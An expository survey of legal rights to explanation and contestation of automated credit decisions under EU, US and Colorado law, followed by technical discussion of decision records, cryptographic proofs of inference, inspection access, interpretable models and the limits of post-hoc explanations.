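Amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, moved faster because legislators wanted to postpone deadlines that were due in August 2026. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring.

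It is less clear whether this also delayed Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is outside the chapter containing the high-risk duties, so its date may not have moved. But the right concerns high-risk systems, and it is awkward to enforce before the rules for those systems apply. A cautious employer would prepare for the August 2026 date.

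Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The old law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one is mainly about notice (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement of the new Act (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). The AI company xAI brought the pending lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026).

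### Inspecting the file and the method

The most useful rights for the woman with a stranger's default on her file are old and have little to do with AI. In the EU, she can demand a copy of the data the bank holds about her and have errors corrected. In the United States, a lender that refuses her because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute the entry, and the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

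Learning how the bank used the data is harder. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the meaning of that phrase was unclear for years. The Court of Justice gave its main interpretation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached this rating, which led to years of litigation.

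The Court held that the agency had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computational step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

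The agency could not withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's. Austrian law had, as a general rule, denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found that incompatible with the GDPR.

The judgment probably entitles applicants to more information than some national courts had required. Górski reports that a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian administrative court required disclosure only of aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual applicant. Income might account for half of the model's scores on average, while one applicant's refusal depended on her credit history. An account of what the agency did with her own data should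 reveal that. European courts have not yet required companies to disclose enough for an applicant to recalculate her score.

Regulators get deeper access under the AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities obtain a high-risk system's source code in some circumstances. Developers must also build such systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to keep records for three years after a decision. Its examples include version identifiers and lists of changes, which would help an investigator establish which model was used to refuse a particular applicant. The statute does not require companies to reveal trade secrets to applicants, but they must tell applicants when they withhold information on this ground.

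### Reasons in the letter

American credit law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks were common. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say merely that she failed to reach the qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

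The law in effect requires a faithful explanation, one that describes what really produced the output, but very little justification. According to the same commentary, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without saying that three years at an address is too short or why short residence should matter. An applicant who has lived at her address for thirty years would know from this that something was wrong, but one who thinks residence is an unfair test would learn only that the lender uses it.

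Colorado may require more detail. In August, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed that companies disclose the decision, the automated system's role in it and the principal reasons for the outcome. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), the draft required specific reasons, and a company that could not explain them accurately would break the rules. This could stop a company from using a model whose outputs it can't explain. The Department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules in November, so the wording may have changed.

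Article 86 of the AI Act entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". For a loan application, those elements could be only facts about the applicant, or could also include the bank's grounds for relying on those facts. The article covers the systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Górski thinks credit applicants must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

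Article 18(8) of that directive gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The directive does not apply to mortgages or, generally, to loans above €100,000.

European regulators have sometimes asked for reasons as well as facts. Górski cites guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national data protection authorities. The guidelines recommend telling people which categories of data an organisation uses, why it considers them pertinent, how it builds a profile from them and why that profile is relevant to the decision. Explaining why the data and profile matter requires justification, but the guidelines are not legally binding. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for giving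 only general information about its procedure after it automatically rejected a credit card application from someone with a good credit rating and a regular high income.

### Does the law need justifiable AI?

Górski argues that lawyers should interpret the right to explanation broadly enough to include a legal justification. He relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how she defends it. People expect a judge to state the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, not to describe her mood or her neurons firing when she decided the case. In Górski's view, technical explanation methods give the applicant something like a description of the judge's neurons.

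Górski adds evidence that these explanation methods serve the wrong audience. Developers use them to find bugs and improve models. Researchers showed lawyers the output of several popular methods, which was text with the influential words highlighted. The lawyers were unsure what to make of it because they were used to facts and arguments. A consumer who gets such output may have an explanation that formally complies with the law but that she can't use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

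He therefore thinks the bank should state the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads from them to the refusal. A bank that buys a score should treat it as a Polish court treats an expert's opinion, which may be persuasive but can't replace the court's own reasons. He finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic.

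This is a scholar's reading, and no judgment he cites adopts it in full. The directive's words could equally mean that the bank must say how much the score mattered. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* fits his criticism of formulas, but the Court still required an explanation, in the form of an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied. Replacing explanation with his standard would also be risky. He wants the justification to be convincing, and a bank could write a convincing one that had nothing to do with the model's output. Górski suggests that a large language model could draft these justifications. He concedes that it might present false information as fact, and hopes to prevent this with a layer of logical rules. An applicant would be safer with both an explanation and a justification, since she could check the bank's argument against the factors that produced her score.

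In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence from a judge who had considered a score from COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending, in part because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. By accepting a justification alone, the court left the defendant able to dispute the judge's reasons but unable to examine how the program had scored him.

### The right to object

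When Article 22 of the GDPR permits an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation gives almost no detail on how to do this. Freiesleben and colleagues quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call the right to contest "barely articulated". Article 22 requires a human to hear the challenge, but doesn't specify who that should be or what evidence should be enough for the challenge to succeed.

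The Consumer Credit Directive is somewhat more definite, because it lets the consumer request a review of both the assessment and the decision to refuse credit. Article 86 of the AI Act gives no right to contest a decision. An explanation obtained under it may give a rejected jobseeker an argument, but she needs another law to challenge the decision. In the United States, a consumer can make a credit agency correct its records, but federal credit law does not require the lender to then reconsider its refusal.

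Colorado's statute sets unusually careful requirements for the person who reviews an automated decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

The statute weakens the right by granting review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review, the adopted rules let a company consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The duty to correct data also excludes opinions, predictions and scores. The woman at the bank could therefore have the stranger's default removed,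 but an applicant with an accurate file could not demand correction of a forecast she thought was wrong.

Enforcement is another weakness. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one full-time post. EU residents, by contrast, can complain to a data protection authority or go to court themselves.

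The Colorado Act may not protect people who depend on public services. It lists essential government services among the areas it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Department's position that the Act doesn't apply to state and local governments. On that reading, a claimant whose benefits were stopped by a state agency would have to rely on other law.

### Does the GDPR already grant access to the model?

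Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR entitles people to more evidence for challenging a decision than companies usually provide. They rely partly on the right to express one's point of view, which they take to include submitting facts that the model ignored. They also argue that a right to explanation covers any information that helps a person understand the decision. This could include "what-if" access, which would let an applicant see how the model responds to a limited number of altered applications. It should arguably also include how much equally good models disagree about the applicant, known as predictive multiplicity.

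They also cite Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They acknowledge that their proposals would be expensive, since a bank would have to train several models to measure multiplicity, and that what-if access could expose proprietary information. They answer that the right to contest may be empty without such evidence, and that if a bank can't support a challenge, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

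The claim about queries is the stronger of the two. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court accepted that information about how different data would have changed the result may satisfy the duty to explain, and what-if access would supply that information. But the Court did not say that the customer may choose which changes to test, and a bank could presumably answer with a few examples it chose itself. The claim about multiplicity has weaker legal support. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a duty. The judgment concerns the procedure the agency applied, while multiplicity depends on models it never used. Freiesleben and colleagues say only that people "arguably" have these rights.

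### What a designer can infer

None of the laws described here requires the model to be readable, and a bank can meet many of the duties they impose without changing its model. It can announce that it uses one, describe the categories of data, publish an address for complaints and authorize a trained employee to reverse a refusal.

Other duties are hard to meet unless engineers prepare for them. To explain the procedure applied to an applicant, the bank must have kept her inputs, the score and the version of the model that produced it. To state accurate principal reasons, it must be able to find out which factors lowered her score. If the woman proves that the default isn't hers, the reviewer must be able to run the corrected application through the model. The AI Act makes some of these capabilities explicit design requirements. High-risk systems must record events automatically and allow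 a human to oversee and override them.

A bank that adds a human reviewer to every decision may fall outside Article 22 if the reviewer exercises real judgement, but it would still have to give explanations under the Consumer Credit Directive in Europe and reasons under federal law in the United States.

The individual rights lead mostly to local contestation. If the woman wins, the bank must correct her file, but her right to contest doesn't let her force the bank to stop matching credit records by name alone. The GDPR separately requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, so a regulator who learned of the practice could order the bank to change it.

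## What makes a decision system open to inspection?

A regulator cannot order a bank to stop matching credit records by name until somebody discovers the practice. The bank can make such faults easier to discover by keeping good records of its decisions, letting outsiders examine the system, or choosing a model that people can read. These measures expose different faults, so a bank that adopts only one may leave serious faults hidden.

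### What a record has to contain

Many organisations record a decision's inputs and outcome, but not which rule somebody applied, to which evidence and on whose authority. Brandes calls a record of these details sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. From these four uses, Brandes derives ten questions for the record to answer. Brandes tests whether each question belongs on the list by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which of the uses would fail.

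Brandes's own examples are a label in a dataset, an image released for advertising and a flagged change to a clinical trial, but the questions also suit a loan. A good record of the woman's refusal might answer them like this (the details are invented):

| Question | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| What did somebody claim, and who was it? | The applicant claimed that she qualified for a loan of €10,000. |
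| Why was the claim not already settled? | Nobody can observe in advance whether she will repay, so the bank has to estimate it. |
| On what material did the bank decide? | Her application and her credit file as they stood on 3 March, including one default, its date, the creditor and the details that linked it to her. |
| Who or what decided? | Version 4.2 of the model made the estimate, and the lending policy turned it into a refusal without human review. |
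| Under which rule, and how did the bank apply it? | Refuse if the estimated probability of default exceeds 10%. Hers was 14%. |
| What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | A refusal of this application only. She may apply again at any time. |
| What does the status not establish? | That she is dishonest, or that another lender should refuse her. |
| What must stay true for the status to hold? | The entries in the credit file belong to her. |
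| Can anyone work the decision out again? | Yes, by running the stored data through the stored version of the model. |
| On what grounds and where can she challenge it? | Wrong data, a wrong calculation or missing circumstances, in writing to the bank's review team. |

The answer about the material matters most to the woman, but "Credit file: one default" would not be detailed enough to help her. An auditor would get more from the stored model, because she could rerun a thousand old applications and compare the results with the recorded ones. If the bank had kept only the scores, the auditor could confirm little beyond the fact that 14 is more than 10.

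Software can check that every field in a decision record is filled in, but not that the answers are useful. Brandes tested a format for such records and found that its standard validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Stricter checks catch empty fields, but not boilerplate. The format's five example records came from areas as different as data labelling and software security, yet all described the same generic route for a challenge.

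Real records have similar weaknesses. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and to submit those reasons to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, using a language model for the first round of coding. In 18 of the statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with the French word for "empty". The sample is small, but it shows that platforms can complete a legally required form without explaining their decisions.

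A record can also be detailed and well organised but false. Brandes rewrote one so that a disputed decision looked unanimous, and it passed every check. A reader could discover the change only by comparing the record with a log someone else had kept.

The record in the table is accurate because the bank did rely on that default, even though its decision was wrong. The woman needs that record to prove the mistake, and she would be much worse off if an employee had deleted the default from it after she complained.

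### Proving that the bank applied its rule

An employee could do that quite easily, since logs are ordinary files that people can rewrite. Kroll, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, recommend cryptographic commitments, which make later changes detectable. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before it takes applications, the bank combines its model file m with a random key r and computes a short string:

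c = H(m, r)

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The bank publishes the string c, perhaps in a newspaper, which fixes the date without revealing anything about the model. If a court later demands the model m and the key r, it can recompute the string and compare it with c. Changing a single number in the model would give a different string, and the bank could not feasibly find another model and key that produce c.

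With a commitment alone, the bank could seal a meaningless file or destroy the key, and nobody would know until a court asked to open the envelope. The court could then punish the bank and assume the worst about the contents, but it still would not know how the bank had made its decision.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For example, a bank can publish three commitments: A to its model f, B to one applicant's data x, and C to the outcome y. It then proves that it knows the contents of all three and that f(x) = y. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model, the data or the outcome. If A is the same for every applicant, the bank used the same model on all of them. If the bank published A before an applicant applied, it did not alter the model after seeing that person's application.

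Kroll and colleagues call this goal procedural regularity. It means that everyone gets the same procedure, and that nobody designed it to disadvantage any particular person. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar tools for government access to encrypted data, where both the records and the rules may be secret.

Decisions that involve chance need a further safeguard. Officials who run a visa lottery could repeat the draw until the people they favour win, and the result would still look random. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program derive all its random numbers from one recorded starting value, taken from a source that no interested party controls, such as a public roll of dice. Anyone with the starting value can then repeat the draw.

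The proof would succeed for the woman at the bank, because the bank did apply its committed model to its committed data, even though the data included a stranger's default. She would find the error only if the bank opened commitment B to her. She would then have roughly what a copy of her credit file gives her, plus assurance that the bank used that file. The assurance has some value, because the bank could no longer correct the file and pretend that it had refused her for some other reason.

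A proof that software matches its specification also doesn't make the specification good. Kroll and colleagues point out that it may still be unlawful or unwise. They suggest proving further properties, such as that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A model could have that property and still penalise career breaks, which are more common among women. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. This is a good reason not to treat a proof as a certificate of fairness, but proofs are still useful for ruling out secret exceptions and after-the-fact changes, which are the faults they are best at excluding.

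### How practical are the proofs?

Proving that a model produced a given output was mostly a proposal in 2017. The main difficulty is that the proof takes far more computation than producing the output. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each pass yields one token (a word or part of a word), so proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days.

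*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. The alternative it proposes takes milliseconds, but its proofs are much larger and include some of the model's weights, which a bank that keeps its model secret may not want to disclose. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that can handle DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and whose proofs stay the same size however large the model is. Small proofs are easy to send and check, but they can still take a lot of computation to produce.

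Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that earlier systems prove the behaviour of a simplified model that calculates with whole numbers, while the real service uses rounded decimals. The two sometimes disagree, and then an honest company can't prove what it actually ran. Song's system leaves the service unchanged and afterwards proves a random sample of the calculations. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

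Under the default settings, however, a company could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song has not yet proved that the fastest version reveals nothing it should hide. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so other cryptographers may still find errors in it.

Most credit models are far smaller than these language models, so proofs are more likely to be practical in lending. *FairZK* (2025) reports generating a proof in 343 seconds that a secret model with 47 million parameters is fair by a stated measure. A bank would need one such proof for each version of its model, not one for each applicant. The method calculates limits on unfairness from the model's parameters and some aggregate information about the inputs.

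*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a method in which a company commits to a model and a dataset and proves that the model meets a fairness standard on that dataset. An inspector would want to know who chose the dataset, since a company could pick one that makes its model look fairer than it is. If a bank used a simple scorecard, the proof would cover only a few additions and should take little computation.

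### What different kinds of access reveal

While proofs are designed for inspectors who are not allowed to look inside a system, Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, consider what inspectors can learn when they have access. They list 15 kinds of information that a company could publish and three kinds of hands-on access, and roughly estimate what each would cost the company. The estimates are based on their own judgement, not on measurements.

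They think publishing documentation generally costs little, because the information often exists already. A bank could describe where its credit records came from, who labelled the past cases, how it filled in missing values and how the model did in tests. Readers can sometimes find a fault from such a description without testing the system themselves. For example, if it states that the credit bureau matches people by name alone, a reader can see that the system might confuse people who share a name.

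Some documentation is harder to provide. A company that bought its data may be unable to find out how it was collected, and publishing a system's goal can provoke a public argument, as happened with the Austrian system for rating jobseekers. The estimates also leave out the cost of running the tests whose results the company publishes. The main weakness of documentation is that readers have to trust the company's account.

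Inspectors can check some of those claims if they have access to the training data, which Hauer and colleagues rate as a medium cost. They could find that the data contains very few young borrowers or predates a recession. If the bank has not removed the names, they might even notice the same default in the files of several people who share a name.

Inspectors with query access can submit applications from two invented people, aged 23 and 65, who are otherwise identical, or test the bank's accuracy claims on cases whose outcomes they already know. Hauer and colleagues consider this the most valuable kind of access for judging whether a system is suitable, but rate its cost as high.

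Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical about testing a system from outside. Testers learn little about inputs they didn't try, even ones very similar to those they tested, or about why two applicants got different answers. An application form with only 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a million ways. If an employee had added a rule to reject a personal enemy, outsiders could test the system for years without triggering the rule.

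Inspectors who have the model's weights can run as many tests as they like on their own computers, where the bank can't watch or interfere. They can also use the model's structure to decide which inputs to try. But they can have the code and weights without understanding them. Hauer and colleagues point out that companies have two programs, one that trains the model and one that applies it. Neither is enough on its own, because the result of training also depends on the data and on settings that the code often doesn't contain. A person can learn very little from reading the weights of a large neural network, although researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to identify the computations inside.

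Inspection is also limited in principle, because Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially if the programmers planned for it. Kroll and colleagues therefore want companies to build in the means of checking from the start instead of relying on inspectors to work everything out later.

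Because models that do well in tests can still fail in use, and staff can misuse the scores, inspectors also need access to the system in operation. Hauer and colleagues suggest, among other methods, surveying people who have seen their own data and results. They rate the cost as high, partly because the company has to protect those people's privacy and make sure the experiment doesn't affect their treatment.

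This is probably the most dependable way to catch the woman's problem, which neither queries nor weights would reveal.

### Secrecy, privacy and gaming

The bank can give an inspector access to its model without publishing anything or opening the model to rivals. Companies object that access will give away trade secrets, and a rival who can query a model freely may indeed be able to build a copy. Hauer and colleagues describe arrangements in which the inspector reads the code on the company's premises, or in which a lawyer holds an up-to-date copy. If the bank uses commitments and proofs, it need not show its model to anyone unless a court orders it to.

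Secrecy can also protect unreliable evidence. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people from the American public defence community about software that the government uses to convict people, such as facial recognition. Several were frustrated that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to scrutinise the software rigorously. This may help that defendant, but the software is still untested when prosecutors use it against the next defendant.

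Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing training data, which contains other people's incomes and debts. Instead of releasing the data, a bank can answer questions about groups, such as the average income of the women it refused. But an average over a very small group can reveal one person's income, so the bank must restrict the questions, which adds to the cost. Privacy is a poor reason to keep the woman from seeing her own file. Although the file contains a stranger's debt by mistake, she can't report the mistake without seeing it.

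The third worry is gaming, as when a job applicant hides "Oxford" in her CV in invisible text. If a tax authority published the signs it uses to detect evasion, evaders would avoid those signs and keep evading tax. Kroll and colleagues add that some features are much easier to game than others. A person can prepare for a standardised test more easily than she can raise her income.

The objection therefore applies mainly to weak indicators. An applicant who learns that defaults count against her can respond by repaying her debts, which is what the bank wants. Hauer and colleagues also cite legal scholars who think companies exaggerate the risk. The objection is also no reason to refuse a confidential audit, because applicants would learn nothing they could exploit.

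### Models that people can read

A scorecard is the simplest readable model. Suppose a bank gives every applicant 40 points, adds 25 for a steady job and 20 for a long history with the bank, subtracts 30 for a default, and lends to anyone with at least 70. A woman with a steady job and a long history with the bank has a stranger's default on her record by mistake. She gets 40 + 25 + 20 − 30 = 55 points and is refused. Without the default she would have 85 and get the loan. Because this sum is the model's actual calculation, it is certain to match what the model did, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

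Additive models keep this structure but replace the fixed points with curves:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, x₁ might be income, and x₂ might be the number of years since the last default. Training fits a separate curve f to each feature. An auditor can print all the curves and look for odd shapes, such as a risk that rises again at very high incomes.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an additive model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Because the effect of asthma was a separate term, doctors could see it and remove it. A neural network could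 learn the same pattern from the same data without anyone noticing.

A person can understand an additive model with ten curves, but probably not one with three hundred. If two features nearly always occur together, training may divide their effect between them arbitrarily, and the separate curves then mean less than they seem to. Additive models also miss effects that depend on a combination of features, such as a debt that is harmless for a salaried worker but dangerous for a freelancer, unless their designers add terms for pairs of features.

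### Correcting a concept

Scorecards need inputs that already mean something, such as income or the number of defaults. They are not much use if the input is an X-ray or a year of bank transactions. Concept bottleneck models are meant to provide some of the same readability for such data. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as first predicting which human-interpretable concepts are present in the input, then predicting the output from those concepts alone. In symbols, c = g(x) and y = f(c), where x is the input, c the list of concept scores and y the output. The first step, g, is usually an opaque network, but the second, f, can be as simple as a scorecard.

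Koh and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and applied the method to knee X-rays. Their model first predicted features that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and then used them to grade the severity of arthritis. A doctor who saw that the model had wrongly predicted a bone spur could correct that feature and get a new grade.

A bank might use a network to read an applicant's transactions and credit records, and have it score three concepts between 0 and 1. It could then calculate risk like this:

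risk = 0.30 − 0.20 × steady income + 0.25 × rising debts + 0.35 × past default

If the woman scores 0.9 for steady income, 0.2 for rising debts and 1 for past default, her risk is 0.30 − 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.52. The bank refuses anyone above 0.40. When she proves that the default isn't hers, a reviewer changes that concept to 0, the risk falls to 0.17, and the bank approves the loan. Nobody has to retrain the model or guess how it would have responded.

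This is only local contestation, because the bank still matches records in the same way. She can dispute a score of 0.2 for rising debts by producing her bank statements, but the model provides no explanation of how the network calculated that score from her transactions.

### When extra information leaks through

The method works only if the concept scores carry no information beyond the concepts themselves. Ye and colleagues report that in practice the scores often carry other information about the input, which then affects the output. Researchers call this concept leakage.

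Suppose two applicants both have moderately rising debts, and the network scores one 0.71 and the other 0.74 for "rising debts". A reader would treat these scores as the same. But if the bank trained both steps together to predict defaults as accurately as possible, the network may have learned to give slightly higher scores to people from poor neighbourhoods. The second step would then use that difference, and the score would partly measure where people live, although it is still called "rising debts".

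Leakage harms both inspection and contestation. An auditor who reads the formula would wrongly conclude that the bank ignores neighbourhoods. A reviewer who replaces 0.74 with the correct value also removes the hidden information, so the result may change by more than the correction justifies.

The bank can round every score to 0 or 1, which leaves much less room for hidden information but also discards real differences of degree. An auditor can look for leakage by comparing people with the same actual debts and checking whether their scores still vary with their postcodes. This requires the true value of the concept for many applicants, which may be expensive to establish.

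### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple, readable models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful features, as it does in most lending and sentencing. One of her examples is a list of three short rules, using only age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. If she is right, a bank cannot assume that using a readable model would harm applicants by refusing more people who would have repaid. Hauer and colleagues adopt her practical conclusion that developers should use only inherently explainable models where explanations are required.

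Rudin also argued that for many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. This is a reason to look for readable models, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset.

Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. These were benchmark datasets, though, and one bank's applicants may differ. A small loss of accuracy can also matter, since an error rate half a percentage point higher would mean 500 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions. A bank that claims it needs an opaque model should therefore have to train a readable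 one on its own data and report the difference in accuracy.

The question is less settled for language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues built concept layers into language models and reported that these models classified texts about as accurately as ordinary ones, and sometimes more accurately. Generating text is harder because a short list of concepts can't determine every word, so for that task they added a second channel with no labelled concepts and trained it to carry as little information as possible about the labelled ones. An inspector can still read and adjust the named concepts, but can't assume that they account for everything the model writes.

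## Can explanations of an opaque model support a challenge?

A bank that chooses an opaque model over a readable one can still send refused applicants post-hoc explanations. Many scholars say such explanations help people contest decisions, but Freiesleben and colleagues complain that few of these scholars say exactly how. Often an explanation only points to something the applicant must then prove by other means.

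### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the bank refuses the woman's application for €10,000 because its model puts her risk of default at 14%, above the limit of 10%. Engineers could explain this with at least three well-known methods. (The outputs for her are invented.)

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application that would have led to a different decision. Software searches for the smallest change that would make the model approve the application. The result might be "If your file had shown no default, the bank would have approved the loan" or "If you had asked for €7,000, the bank would have approved the loan", and both can be true of the same application.

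LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how each feature affects the model's output. It makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs them through the model and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights might be plus 6 percentage points of risk for the recorded default, plus 1.5 for every extra €1,000 and minus 3 for her steady job. These weights are approximate and hold only for applications similar to hers.

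The Anchors method searches for a short rule that almost settles the decision. For her, the rule might be "The bank refuses applicants who have a recorded default and ask for more than €8,000". A precision of 97% would mean that the model refused 97% of the altered copies of her application that satisfied the rule, whatever their other details.

Three of these four outputs mention the default, and any of the three would alert a woman who has never defaulted. The advice to ask for €7,000 is just as accurate, but it would not help her discover the error.

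### What a strange explanation proves

An applicant whose file is correct needs to find some other fault. She might notice that an explanation conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. Their model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more raised this applicant's chance of approval, the opposite of what most people would expect.

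The model was poor. They had let it overfit, meaning it learned quirks of the past cases, and it got only 68% of the test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right. They also deliberately picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The example therefore shows that such oddities occur, but not how often.

Even if the applicant's intuition is sound, it may not show that the bank decided her own case wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why by distinguishing four levels of error. Let d̂(x) be the model's decision for an applicant with features x, and d(x) the decision that the bank's threshold requires, given the actual probability that people with those features repay. "Nearby" means within a chosen small distance ε of the applicant's recorded features.

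| Level | What has gone wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some possible applicant nearby | A LIME weight that points in the wrong direction |
| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for some possible applicant nearby: d̂(x) ≠ d(x) | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision about this applicant is not the one her true features warrant | Wrong data about her, or disagreement among equally good models |
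| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the truth about her, for example because she would have repaid | Further facts that overrule the prediction, which are usually the closest anyone can get |

If the data are correct, an epistemically contestable decision is also somewhere contestable, because the applicant counts as one of the people near her own position. If a decision is somewhere contestable, the model is somewhere inaccurate. These implications don't extend to the normative level. A woman with a true default risk of 5% might be one of the 5 in 100 who default, and then the bank's refusal would be epistemically wrong but normatively right.

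Their theorem about counterfactuals uses the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. If that intuition is correct for an applicant and her counterfactual, and the two are less than ε apart, then the decision is somewhere contestable. The bank ought to treat both alike, but the model refuses one and approves the other, so it must be wrong about at least one of them, though the theorem does not establish which.

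A small example shows that the applicant may be the one the model got right. Suppose a single number x between 0 and 1 describes each applicant, people with the number x repay with probability x, and the bank lends if that probability is above 0.5. Its model wrongly estimates the probability as 2x for everyone below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the bank refuses her. A slightly different applicant at 0.26 would get an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. (The paper puts the second applicant at 0.25, which gives exactly 0.5 and so doesn't quite exceed the threshold.)

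The applicant at 0.2 can complain that the bank would have lent to someone almost identical. But the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so the bank should have refused them both, and could admit the error without lending to her.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its weights point in the wrong direction, the model's probabilities are wrong for some inputs near the one being explained, but they may all be on the correct side of the decision threshold.

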